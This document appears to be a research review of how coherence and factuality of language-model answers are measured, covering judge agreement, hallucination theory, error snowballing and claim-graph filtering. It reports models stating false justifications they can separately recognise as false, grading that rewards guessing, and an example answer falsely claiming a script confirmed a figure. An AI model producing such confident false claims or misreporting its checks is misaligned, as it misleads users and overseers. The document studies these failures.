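In one experiment, each collection contained 500 passages of web text. A fresh set of human passages scored 0.002, passages by GPT-2-large (an OpenAI model from 2019) scored 0.20, and passages by four small models that don't write word by word scored between 0.51 and 0.58. An LLM judge using the prompt from the table above ranked the sources in broadly the same order, but it gave the human passages an average of only 4.0 out of 10. This is probably because the researchers had packed the web text into blocks of exactly 512 tokens (words or parts of words), which can start in the middle of one article and run into another. An average coherence score therefore depends partly on how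 evaluators cut up the text.

CHORD's ranking of eight versions of GPT-2 also had a correlation of 0.98 with human judgments of which texts made sense. That is impressive, but eight systems is a small sample, GPT-2 is very old, and several existing measures reached about 0.9 on the same data.

CHORD's main limitation for technical answers is that it can't score the heater answer by itself. A developer could use it to compare hundreds of a model's answers with hundreds written by engineers. But a large distance between the two sets could reflect differences in style or subject as well as coherence, because the hidden states carry information about all three.

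### Tests with damaged texts

A good coherence measure should give a text a worse score when someone damages its order or logic. The traditional test is to shuffle a text's sentences and check whether a model can tell the result from the original. This is now easy for models, and Liu and Strube cite a 2021 system that got 97.9% right. Rating real texts is much harder. On one standard set of emails, forum posts and reviews, a model that read only the text scored about 60% at rating coherence as low, medium or high. Success on shuffled text is therefore weak evidence that a measure can grade ordinary answers.

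Liu and colleagues built a more demanding test from 500 human passages, which they damaged in nine ways. Some changes were crude, such as repeating sentences or inserting ones from other documents. Others altered only the logic of up to three sentences. For example, they had a language model rewrite one sentence to contradict another in the passage. As a control, the same model paraphrased sentences without changing their meaning.

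They tried CHORD, their own judge prompt, and a version of G-Eval, all using Qwen3.5-27B. The table gives the results for six of the nine kinds of damage at full strength. Each number is how far the score moved, divided by its normal variation between sets of undamaged human text.

| Change to the text | Judge prompt | G-Eval | CHORD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless paraphrase | 0.3 | 0.6 | 6.0 |
| Cause and effect reversed | 9.5 | 5.2 | 25.6 |
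| Contradiction | 16.2 | 9.9 | 84.3 |
| Topic drift | 16.9 | 18.8 | 79.7 |
| Broken transition | 26.0 | 33.9 | 331 |
| Sentences reordered | 28.1 | 41.4 | 358 |
| Sentences from other documents | 53.0 | 77.6 | 1,082 |

All three methods reacted reliably more to each of the nine kinds of damage than to the harmless paraphrase. CHORD's numbers are much larger, so it could probably detect a problem from fewer texts, but it also reacted more to the paraphrase than the other two did.

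The order of the rows matters more for technical answers. All three methods reacted least to reversed causes, and both judges reacted second least to contradictions. Reordered sentences and foreign material are easy to detect, but current models rarely produce them. The results for reversed causes may partly reflect mild edits, since the paper's example only changes "You may opt out at any time" to "opt in".

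These results are also averages over hundreds of passages. With that many passages, a small average drop in score can be a clear signal, so the test doesn't show that a judge would mark down a particular answer for contradicting itself. The nine kinds of damage also don't include a wrong step in a calculation.

Naming a property in the prompt doesn't guarantee that the score responds to it. Liu and colleagues also tested UniEval, an older evaluation model, with the question "Is this a coherent and logically consistent passage?" Its response to contradictions counts as a miss, at 1.8 compared with 1.1 for harmless paraphrases, and it didn't respond to reversed causes at all.

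### Agreement between judges

Two strong judge models can disagree considerably about coherence even with the same prompt. Keith-Norambuena and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT 5.1 rate the same sequences of news articles. The correlation between their coherence scores was 0.53, so one judge's scores account for only about 28% of the variation in the other's. When the same judges rated how well the articles supported a given viewpoint, the correlation was 0.88.

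Part of the gap may come from the texts and the prompt. The three methods that produced the sequences had average coherence scores between 6.2 and 6.3 out of 10, and the prompt steered the judges towards scores of 4 to 7. Correlations tend to be low when the items differ little. Average viewpoint scores varied far more, from about 2 to 7 depending on the viewpoint. The correlation of 0.53 therefore suggests that a single judge's score is a poor way to choose between two reasonably coherent answers, though the judges may agree more when comparing a clear text with a garbled one.

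Razdan and Balamurugan found a similar pattern on 240 chatbot answers. Scores from Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro had a rank correlation of 0.64 for coherence and 0.89 for how strongly an answer showed a trait such as flattery. The two judges had different prompts, so some of the disagreement may be about what coherence means. DeepSeek was more consistent with itself. In the later rescoring, 195 pairs of answers happened to have identical text, and DeepSeek gave both answers the same score in 193 of them. The scores in the other two pairs differed by 10 and 20 points.

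Agreement with human ratings is also modest, and it can depend even on how the scale is numbered. Fujinuma (2025), in *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had small models rate the coherence of SummEval's news summaries on a five-point scale numbered 0–4, 1–5, 2–6 or 3–7. The correlation between Llama 3.1 8B's ratings and the human ratings was 0.26 with the 2–6 numbering and 0.45 with 3–7. For Qwen2.5 14B, it was 0.31 with 2–6 and 0.47 with 1–5.

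This seems to happen because models favour particular numbers. On the 2–6 scale, the Llama models tended to answer 4 whatever the summary was like. Smaller models from the same family often share this bias, so Fujinuma used a small model's preferences to correct the larger one's. This raised Qwen2.5 14B's average rank correlation with human ratings from 0.39 to 0.44. Larger judges may be less sensitive to the numbering, but Fujinuma tested none above 14 billion parameters.

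## Why can an answer be coherent and still wrong?

A coherence score depends almost entirely on the text, and a false statement can fit the surrounding text as well as a true one, so an answer can score high on coherence and low on factuality. Training and grading make this more likely because they favour plausible guesses. A model that has written one error also tends to make the rest of its answer agree with it.

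### False statements that fit

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes asking three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", Llama answered "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games", and DeepSeek gave a title about algebraic methods. All three titles were wrong, but each sounds like the title of a computer science thesis. Replacing the wrong title with the real one would make any of these answers correct but no more coherent.

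Some errors contradict something else in the text, as the energy figure in the heater answer does, but a wrong title, date or citation usually has nothing nearby to contradict it.

### Training on plausible text

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word across a huge collection of text, a stage called pretraining. Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining leads to errors even if every statement in the collection is true. Their proof compares writing a true statement with the easier task of recognising one.

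Suppose every plausible statement is either valid (in the set V) or an error (in the set E). A test contains valid statements and random errors in equal parts. The language model takes the test by accepting any statement to which it gives a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Let err_iiv be the share of the test it gets wrong (IIV stands for "Is It Valid") and err the probability that it writes an error when generating text. Then

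err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, is the difference between how often the model's own output passes the threshold and how often real text does.

For example, a question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know". Suppose real text always gives the right date, but that date was not in the model's training data, and the model gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is just under the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects every date and gets half the test wrong. Nothing passes the threshold, so δ is 0, and the bound is 2 × 0.5 − 2/364 = 0.995. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 0.997.

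A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors. This is consistent with the inequality because its one reply always passes the threshold while real text never does, so δ is 1 and the bound falls below zero. But pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions just by rescaling its probabilities. Training a model to imitate text well therefore leads it to guess.

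Kalai and colleagues also derive a rule of thumb that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The full theorem subtracts a term that shrinks as the number of training examples grows. With δ at zero, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 8% for a million examples and 18% for a hundred million.

Language models write coherently more reliably than they reproduce facts, partly because recurring patterns are easier to learn than isolated facts. Grammar and spelling follow patterns that recur throughout the training text, so models learn them almost perfectly. The same is probably true of the patterns that make a text coherent, such as stating a cause before its effect. A model can't work out a birthday that appears in only one obituary from patterns in other text, so it is more likely to get the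 date wrong.

The theory leaves some errors unexplained. Book and article references usually appear many times, on personal pages and in other papers' bibliographies, yet models have often made up false ones. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), an updated version of the paper, suggests that a neural network may be a poor way to store references. Arithmetic errors also have separate causes. The theory's notion of truth is limited too. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the earlier framework behind this work counts as a fact any statement that the source of the training text could produce.

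### Grading that rewards a guess

After pretraining, developers train models further, partly to reduce hallucination. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests undermine this by rewarding guessing. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns none, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) finds the same problem in four other well-known benchmarks and adds that developers reward guessing directly when they use a benchmark's score as a training reward.

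Most of these tests have short answers, but scores for long answers can also reward guessing. When an answer has S supported claims out of T, and S is below the target K, F1@K simplifies to 2S/(T + K). Adding a claim raises the expected score if the claim's chance of being supported is above S/(T + K), which is half the current F1@K. The heater answer, with four true claims out of eight and K = 8, scores 0.5, so another claim would raise its expected score if it had more than a 25% chance of being supported. If the answer were scored on precision alone, that chance would have to be above 50%.

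Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question. For a confidence threshold t, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds t. At t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points.

The 2026 paper tested four models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, on 4,326 short factual questions. To reduce hallucination, each model answered twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. Under ordinary grading, this method lowered every model's accuracy, for example from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro, so a developer optimizing for accuracy would reject it. When the grading rule was stated and wrong answers carried a one-point penalty, the method raised Gemini's score from 0.46 to 0.55 and improved the other three models' scores too. Without the method, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would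 have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

Stating the rule doesn't guarantee that a model follows it. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four small open models. Telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 0.75. With that instruction, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. The larger models in the 2026 paper did abstain more as the threshold rose, so this weak response to the threshold may be mainly a problem with small models.

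Moon's result weakens the proposed remedy more than the explanation. Testing the explanation directly requires changing the rewards during training. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) did this and found that a moderate reward for "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models. This supports the incentive explanation but doesn't show how much of today's hallucination comes from grading.

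The account also doesn't imply that hallucination is inevitable. Kalai and colleagues note that a program could avoid it by using a database and a calculator and answering "I don't know" to everything else. Proofs that hallucination is inevitable rely on functions that no computer can calculate, and *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) disputes the proofs' practical importance.

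### Errors that spread through an answer

Models also make false statements that they can identify as false. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on three sets of 500 yes/no questions: whether a number is prime, whether a US senator from a given state attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connects two cities. Both models nearly always answered "Yes" or "No" before giving any reasoning. ChatGPT was right 40% of the time and GPT-4 17%.

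The models justified their wrong answers with false claims. GPT-4 wrote that 9,677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745, but 13 × 745 is 9,685. When the researchers asked in a new conversation whether 13 divides 9,677, GPT-4 correctly said no. GPT-4 rejected 87% of its own false claims when asked about them separately, and ChatGPT rejected 67%. Zhang and colleagues use the term "snowballing" for this pattern, in which a model commits to an error and then produces further errors to justify it.

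The low accuracy is weaker evidence than it seems. Every number in the first set was prime, and every correct answer in the other two was "No", so a model biased toward the opposite answer would fail regardless of its knowledge. The separate checks are better evidence because they show that missing knowledge didn't cause most of the false justifications.

Asking the models to think step by step removed all the errors on senators and cut the error rate to at most 10% on primes and 30% on flights. About 95% of GPT-4's remaining errors involved snowballing, now from a mistake in an earlier step.

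Snowballing adds false claims to an answer but keeps it coherent. In the heater answer, the wrong energy figure leads to a wrong time and a wrong conclusion. Suppose the model had kept 7.8 kWh but then written that heating takes 3.5 hours and that three hours are not enough. Factuality would rise, with six of the eight claims true instead of four, but coherence would fall, because 7.8 divided by 3 is not 3.5. To raise factuality without lowering coherence, the model would also have to correct the energy figure.

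It is less clear whether errors also spread between loosely related facts. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) found that a claim was more likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim than after a supported one. It was 1.08 times as likely in a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters and 1.71 times as likely in one with 8 billion. But the larger model made fewer errors in both cases. After a supported claim, the risk was 74% in the small model and 29% in the larger one, which implies about 80% and 50% after an unsupported claim.

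The paper's title therefore overstates the problem. On one set of long answers, the error rate of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 11% at the start of an answer to about 28% at the end. The smallest model's rose from 63% to about 72%. The larger model's error rate rose more but was far lower throughout.

Chakrabarti also found that a model's uncertainty about the next word jumps when it begins a false claim, then halves within one token, while its disagreement with a stronger model takes three to five tokens to halve. The text becomes easy to continue again even though the error is still there. A common way to detect false claims is to sample several answers and measure how much their meanings differ. This signal was about 30% weaker for false claims that followed another false claim than for the first in a series.

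Reducing the spread of this disagreement cut unsupported claims by 35–74%. That suggests the disagreement helps cause later errors, but the intervention used the stronger model's probabilities at every step, which may have added some of that model's knowledge to the answers. In a cleaner test, Zhao and colleagues planted a false date in biographies and found almost no effect on later claims. But the date had little bearing on the other facts, whereas the heating time depends directly on the energy. Snowballing is therefore a bigger concern in derivations than in lists of facts.

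Models that reason at length before answering can revise their work, but they often don't:

- *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* (2026) examined 484 wrong answers to maths problems from four models. It classed 89% as cases in which the model kept building on an early mistake. The share was lowest, at 80%, for the largest model.
- *FoE* (2026) found that reflection removed very little of the growing tree of errors, and that models corrected themselves less well in later attempts at a solution than in the first.
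- *Cognitive Pivot Points and Visual Anchoring* (2026) found a similar pattern in models that reason about images. Even when prompted to reflect, they seldom corrected themselves, and some apparent checks only confirmed what the model had already written.

The 89% is a share of wrong answers, so it doesn't measure how often these models are wrong. But it does mean a long, orderly chain of reasoning is weak evidence that the first step was right.

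Passing text between models can make errors harder to find. In *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026), false facts went through four stages, from raw statement to approved conclusion, and GPT-4o's detection rate fell by 21 percentage points along the way. Using the same tools to check between stages, instead of only at the end, reduced the share of surviving false facts by 42 percentage points.

### Relevance and correctness in Colombian law

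*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 737 free-text questions without web access. LLM judges scored each answer for relevance, meaning how directly it addressed the question, and for correctness against an expert's answer. Average relevance ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across models, while average correctness ranged from 0.31 to 0.45.

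Across all 11,055 answers, the rank correlation between the two scores was 0.08. Within a single model, it averaged 0.10. When each of the 15 models' scores were averaged, the correlation between those averages was −0.46. Models with more relevant answers therefore tended to be less correct, though with so few models this could be chance (p = 0.08).

The relevance score doesn't measure coherence, because a muddled answer can still address the question. It doesn't measure fluency either, although Manrique and colleagues describe the result as a gap between fluency and correctness. Readability formulas come closer to measuring fluency, but they showed no clear relation to correctness across models once the researchers allowed for answer length.

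Length may also explain part of the negative trend. Qwen2.5 72B wrote the shortest answers, averaging 72 words, and had the highest relevance (0.82) but a correctness of 0.34. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the longest, averaging 150 words, and scored 0.74 for relevance and 0.43 for correctness. A short answer stays on the question, but a longer one can include more of the points in the expert's answer. Ranking the models by correctness gives almost the same order as a separate multiple-choice test (ρ = 0.94), so the correctness scores are not just noise.

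The errors fit the statistical account fairly well. Models did worst at naming the judge who decided a case (0.24) and much better at explaining how two concepts differ (0.51). Of 5,140 citations to legal rules checked, 53% were correct and 45% pointed to a real but wrong rule, with an article number that reads just like a correct one. Fewer than 2% pointed to a rule that doesn't exist.

### Presentation and support in deep research reports

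Three evaluations of deep research systems each scored reports on both writing and evidence. Their evidence scores mostly measure faithfulness to cited sources, which is only a partial substitute for factuality.

*Beyond Single-shot Writing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) scored presentation with ten yes/no questions about organisation, formatting and language. The table averages the results over three question sets. A claim counts as supported if a source it cites backs it up, so uncited claims lower the scores in the last column.

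| System | Presentation | Cited claims supported | All claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain Open Deep Research | 99.7% | 76.4% | 45.9% |
| DR Tulu | 97.8% | 69.0% | 52.5% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 96.9% | 69.1% | 34.6% |
| Perplexity Sonar Deep Research | 90.2% | 74.5% | 61.8% |

LangChain's system ranks first on presentation and on cited claims. Perplexity's ranks last on presentation but first on all claims. Presentation scores are so high that the top three systems barely differ on them.

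In the same paper, Chen and colleagues asked Perplexity's system to reflect on its report and revise it. The presentation score rose by 2.5 to 6.0 points, but the share of cited claims with support fell by 56 to 67 percentage points, to below one in six. Lost or broken links could account for some of this drop, but anyone looking only at the presentation score would have thought the revision improved the report.

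*Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* is the only one of the three with a separate coherence score. Its evidence score runs from −1 (no support) to 1 (full support).

| System | Coherence (0–4) | Overall quality (0–4) | Average support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 3.60 | 3.07 | 0.42 |
| Qwen | 3.40 | 3.54 | 0.55 |
| OpenAI | 3.29 | 3.28 | 0.49 |
| Gemini | 3.15 | 2.93 | 0.46 |

Here Perplexity ranks first on coherence and last on support. Its reports were by far the shortest, at about 1,200 tokens versus 5,500 to 9,200 for the others, and a short text is easier to keep coherent. With only four systems, one unusual system can decide the result.

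*How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (OPPO AI Agent Team, 2025) reports readability and citation accuracy for ten systems. The rank correlation between the two measures is about 0.47 across all ten systems, but about zero without Gemini and OpenAI's o3, which lead on both. Perplexity and MiroThinker, for example, have nearly the same readability (41.1 and 40.4), but their citation accuracy is 5% and 42%.

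So the writing scores and evidence scores don't reliably rank systems alike, at least among systems of similar strength.

### When the scores rise together

The two scores should rise together when systems differ greatly in ability. A much stronger model usually writes better, has learned more facts and uses sources more accurately, which probably explains why Gemini and o3 led on both measures. Between similar systems, differences in answer length, formatting and search matter more, and these can raise one score while lowering the other.

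The link between coherence and factuality scores should also be stronger when errors can be detected from the text alone. A judge that follows a derivation can notice a contradiction and lower both scores, but it can't detect a wrong date this way.

The scores sometimes agree because of what the evaluator measures. In the table from *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports*, overall quality correlates much more closely with average support across systems (ρ = 0.8) than coherence does (ρ = −0.2). Overall quality also includes completeness and insight, which may depend on the same research skills as good citations. An evaluator's overall impression can also influence both ratings, as Hosking and colleagues found with human raters. Planting errors in fluent reports can separate this effect from real agreement because it changes the facts but not the writing.

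## Can every statement be true and the answer still be unsound?

Yes. A true statement can mislead because of where it appears in an answer. For example, it may seem to explain the next statement when it doesn't. Scoring claims one at a time ignores these connections, so an answer can have perfect factual precision and still lead readers to a false conclusion.

Suppose someone asks why a water tank now uses less electricity, and a model replies:

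> The owner fitted a new heating element. The tank's electricity use fell from 12 to 10 kWh a day. The owner wrapped the tank in insulation.

All three statements are true, but the events happened in the opposite order. The owner insulated the tank, its electricity use fell, and the new element came last. The answer implies that the element reduced electricity use, which is impossible because the drop came first. The answer's precision is 3/3, the same as if the sentences were in the right order.

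### What a list of claims leaves out

Splitting an answer into atomic claims discards their order and hides confusions of reference, such as when "the tank" means one tank in the first sentence and a neighbour's in the second. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, reports finding no criterion in the literature it reviews that guarantees splitting a claim preserves its truth.

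Splitting an answer into separate claims can lose a causal link that the text states, as with the "therefore" in the heater answer. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) gives the example of a sentence claiming that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both halves are true, but the "because" is false. Like VeriFact, the extractor in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) tries to restore missing links, including those of time, cause and comparison. If the link survives, splitting can help. In an example from *CREDENCE* (2026), a checker accepted a three-part claim about a gene variant but rejected the part containing "causes" when it stood alone.

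The checker must then treat the link as something that can be false. *TRUST Agents* (2026) describes a system that checks the parts of a claim and combines the verdicts with a logical formula. The system turns "if A then B" into "not A, or B", which is true whenever A and B are both true. If it read the Mount Fuji sentence as an "if–then" statement, it would accept the sentence. The error in the tank answer is harder to catch because no sentence states the false cause.

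Emphasis and omission can mislead too. If the tank's owner was away for half the month, an answer that omits this can still contain no false statements. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) notes that losing caveats or counterevidence can make the remaining facts misleading, even when many facts survive.

*MisleadQA* (2026) measured a related effect in six language models, using questions that each model had answered correctly without help. When given a true statement that didn't apply to the question, the models switched to the wrong answer it suggested 29% of the time. The rate was 73% for OLMo-2-13B and between 16% and 26% for the other five. False statements that did apply misled the models 75% of the time on average.

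### True facts about different people

Chiang and Lee tested whether language models confuse people who share a name. They used 500 names, each shared by several people on Wikipedia (4.6 on average). For each name, they gave the models five retrieved Wikipedia passages and asked for a biography based only on those passages.

Llama-2-13b-chat wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth date belongs to a swimmer and the death date to an American football figure, but the text reads as if it were about one man. Every claim in the biography has support on one of the two Wikipedia pages, so its FActScore is 100%. Checking citations wouldn't reveal the problem, because each cited page can support its claim.

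Chiang and Lee propose a corrected measure, D-FActScore. It groups the claims that a reader would take to be about the same person, finds the person who best matches each group, and checks the whole group against that person's page alone. Human annotators applied both measures to 100 biographies from each of three models:

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 98.3% | 92.1% |
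| Llama-2-13b-chat | 94.8% | 78.4% |
| Tulu-v2-13b-dpo | 91.9% | 83.2% |

The correction reverses the order of Llama and Tulu. Llama copied more sentences from the passages, which kept its individual claims accurate, but it was worse at distinguishing between the people. An automatic version of D-FActScore ranked the three models in the same order as the annotators did, but it gave Llama 86.4%, missing about half of the drop.

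These models are old, and the researchers chose the names to cause confusion, so the gaps don't show how often ordinary answers merge people. But technical subjects also have many shared names, such as two versions of a program or two pumps in the same product line. An answer could combine the pressure limit of one pump with the flow rate of the other, and each figure would still match a real data sheet.

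### True events in the wrong order

In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) built a benchmark, MontageLie, of stories that keep the original events but put them in a false order. It starts from 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. GPT-4o-mini split each summary into events, and software shuffled them. GPT-4o-mini then wrote a new story by adding one event at a time, having been told that each happened after the text so far. The stories have four difficulty levels, with 80–90% of event pairs in the wrong order at the easiest and 5–15% at the hardest. People checked 200 stories and found that at least 98% at each level kept the original events intact.

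The test is whether a scorer gives the true summary a higher score than the shuffled one. The measure, AUC-ROC, is roughly the share of these comparisons the scorer gets right, so guessing gives 50%.

| Scorer | Average over four levels | Hardest level |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 50.5% | 49.7% |
| AlignScore (checks sentence by sentence) | 56.6% | 56.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini judging the whole text | 64.2% | 58.6% |
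| DoveScore | 65.3% | 57.9% |

FActScore did no better than guessing, which is what one would expect of a method that ignores order. DoveScore is Zheng and colleagues' repair. It separates events from descriptions, checks both against the source, and then compares the order of the correct events in the text with their order in the source:

DoveScore = w × (share of events correct) × (order score) + (1 − w) × (share of descriptions correct)

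Here w is the share of facts that are events, and the order score is 1 minus the share of event pairs in the wrong order. The tank answer contains three correct events and no descriptions, and all three pairs are reversed. Its order score and DoveScore are therefore both 0, while its FActScore is 1.

DoveScore beats FActScore by 15 points, but it uses GPT-4o-mini and beats that same model judging the whole text by only one point. It also can't detect a false cause when the order of events is right. Suppose the owner had fitted the element on Monday and the insulation on Tuesday, and electricity use had fallen on Wednesday. An answer that left out the insulation would get a perfect order score and still credit the element with the drop.

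Stronger models also have trouble spotting a false claim when its individual facts are right. Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *When Verification Fails*, gave eight commercial models scientific evidence and asked whether it supported various claims. The usual false claims had an obvious flaw, such as a changed number, while the harder ones kept the directly checkable facts intact but misstated how they were related. Every model rejected the harder claims less often. On claims about charts, GPT-5.4's rejection rate fell from 92.5% to 87.7% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 87.3% to 60.6%.

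Giving the models a list of the relevant facts didn't consistently help, but explaining how those facts relate did. The models therefore seem to have more trouble combining facts than finding them, and a longer list of verified atomic claims wouldn't solve the problem.

### Coherent factuality

For step-by-step reasoning, Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, propose a stricter standard than counting true claims. Let X be the question, C the body of established truth, and y₁, y₂, …, yₙ the claims in order. The answer is coherently factual if, for every i,

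yᵢ is deducible from y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁, X and C.

The paper's main example is a problem about points on a straight line. A model works out the slope in two ways, sets the two results equal, and correctly finds p = 8. It then makes an algebra mistake and gets q wrong. An earlier filtering method, which treats claims as independent, removes the mistake but also the second formula for the slope. The next line still begins "Setting these equal", although only one formula is left. Every remaining claim is true, so the answer passes a count of true claims, but it fails the test of coherent factuality because a reader can no longer follow how the model got p.

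However, the definition doesn't catch the problem with the tank answer. If the owner's records count as established truth, each statement follows directly from them, and the false cause isn't one of the claims. Rubin-Toles and colleagues acknowledge that the definition accepts irrelevant statements as long as they are logically consistent. They also tried their method on biographies and got nonsensical results, because the facts in a biography mostly don't depend on one another. Coherent factuality is therefore a standard for derivations and proofs, and merged biographies and shuffled events need other checks.

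### Filtering with a graph of claims

Rubin-Toles and colleagues also built a filter that removes claims until what remains is likely to be coherently factual:

1. A language model splits the answer into claims and draws a graph with an arrow from each claim to those that rely on it.
2. The model answers the question five more times. A claim gets a low risk score if it appears in most of these answers and a high one if it appears in few. One version of the method also takes into account the scores of the claims that rely on it.
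3. The filter keeps claims whose risk is at or below a threshold.
4. It then removes any claim that relies, directly or indirectly, on one that it has already removed.

The table applies this to the eight-claim heater answer, with invented risk scores and a threshold of 0.3.

| Claim | Relies on | Risk | Kept by risk alone | Kept with the graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 4.19 kJ per kg per degree | – | 0 | Yes | Yes |
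| 2. 200 litres weigh 200 kg | – | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Rise of 45 degrees | – | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| 4. 7.8 kWh | 1, 2, 3 | 0.8 | No | No |
| 5. 2.6 hours | 4 | 0.2 | Yes | No |
| 6. A script confirmed it | 5 | 1.0 | No | No |
| 7. Heat loss adds time | – | 0.2 | Yes | Yes |
| 8. Three hours suffice | 5, 7 | 0.2 | Yes | No |

The graph removes the heating time and the conclusion because both rely on the energy figure. But if the model had repeated 7.8 kWh in all five extra answers, the figure's risk score would have been 0 and the filter would have kept the error.

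The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method for turning risk scores into a guarantee. People first label a set of calibration answers. For each one, the method finds the lowest threshold at which the filtered answer contains an error. Suppose there are 19 calibration answers and the user accepts an error rate α of 10%. The method sorts the 19 values and sets the threshold just below the second lowest. If the new question is of the same kind, its own value is equally likely to fall in any of the 20 positions among the others. In 18 of those positions the filtered answer has no error, which gives 90%. In general, for n calibration answers,

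1 − α ≤ P(filtered answer is coherently factual) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

The lower limit holds even if the graph is poor. The upper limit requires a good graph and assumes that every unfiltered answer contains an error.

This guarantee applies to the average over many questions, so a particular answer doesn't necessarily have a 90% chance of being sound. It also doesn't ensure that answers are useful, because an empty answer contains no errors and counts as a success.

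On competition mathematics, Rubin-Toles and colleagues reached 90% coherent factuality while keeping about 80% of the claims. When GPT tried again by completing answers filtered with the graph, its error rate fell from 28% to 10%. Completing answers filtered by the earlier method lowered it only to 26%. Both filters had a 5% target error rate.

Stricter targets can remove far more true claims. Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng (2026), in *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality*, found that the method removes up to 60% of true claims when the target is above 90%. In one case it removed all 12 claims, though all were correct, because the solution used a valid technique that rarely appeared in the extra answers. Hittesdorf and colleagues trained a scorer that also uses a claim's place in the graph, and it kept nine of the 12. At a 97% target, their scorer raised the average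 number of claims kept per problem from 0.73 to 1.76, but the original solutions averaged 7.3.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Conformal Reasoning with Valid Factuality Control for Large Language Models*, also found that the 2025 method often returned nothing. They apply the threshold while the model is still reasoning and stop it when the estimated risk gets too high. Their system can guarantee at a chosen rate that an answer contains no false claims. It can instead guarantee that the answer includes every true claim in the full reasoning, but then it may let some false ones through.

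### The extension to physics

*Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (Mo, Tan and Zhang, July 2026) extends coherent factuality to physics problems. Its definition also requires each claim to agree with physical law. This adds little in theory, since a claim deduced correctly from the question and established physics already does. In practice, the method differs by checking each step as the model writes it, using rules such as energy conservation and matching units. If a step fails, the model tries a different continuation from the last verified point.

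The system answered 50.1% of problems correctly on PhyX, a physics benchmark, compared with 45.8% for GPT-4 and 49.8% for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. It scored 91.7% for scientific validity, against 76.8% for GPT-4.

I don't think these results show that the claim graph helps. A version with the step-by-step checks but no graph scored higher on both measures, with 53.1% accuracy and 92.1% validity. Mo and colleagues also give two different accuracies for GPT-4, 43.5% and 45.8%, and repeat whole passages of the 2025 paper, including its account of the failed biography experiment. Checking steps early is a reasonable idea, but it needs a more careful test.

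### Whether a reader can check the reasoning

Deep research reports mix evidence, interpretation and advice, so few of their conclusions follow strictly from what comes before. Zhao, Huan and colleagues (2026), in *ReportLogic*, therefore ask whether a reader can trace, understand and verify the reasoning. They divide this into eight criteria:

| What the reader needs to do | Criteria |
|---|---|
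| Trace the argument through the report | A clear position that answers the question; sections that each serve the argument; no contradictions |
| Understand each step | New concepts explained before use; explicit links between neighbouring points |
| Verify the conclusions | Enough relevant evidence; stated reasons why it supports the conclusion; suitable limits and counterarguments |

Three trained annotators compare two reports on the same question, and the majority decides which is better. For each pair, a language model turns the criteria into specific questions and identifies the passages to inspect. A trained judge model agreed with the human verdicts 73–75% of the time.

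Their analysis of losing reports found three recurring faults. Some reports made claims that were plausible separately but couldn't all be true. Others used smooth transitions in place of reasoning, or asserted a cause without explaining how it worked. The tank answer has a similar fault, since it doesn't explain why a new element would save electricity.

*ReportLogic* compares reports in pairs, so it shows which one is better reasoned but not whether either is sound. By design, it doesn't assess whether claims are true, so a well-argued report built on wrong figures can win. It therefore complements a factuality score but can't replace one.

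### Deducible for which reader?

One objection to coherent factuality is that "deducible" depends on the reader. An engineer may accept 10.5 kWh from the volume and temperatures alone, while a school pupil needs to see the multiplication. What counts as established truth also varies. A solution can usually assume that √2 is irrational, unless that is what it has to prove. Rubin-Toles and colleagues accept this and leave "deducible" undefined.

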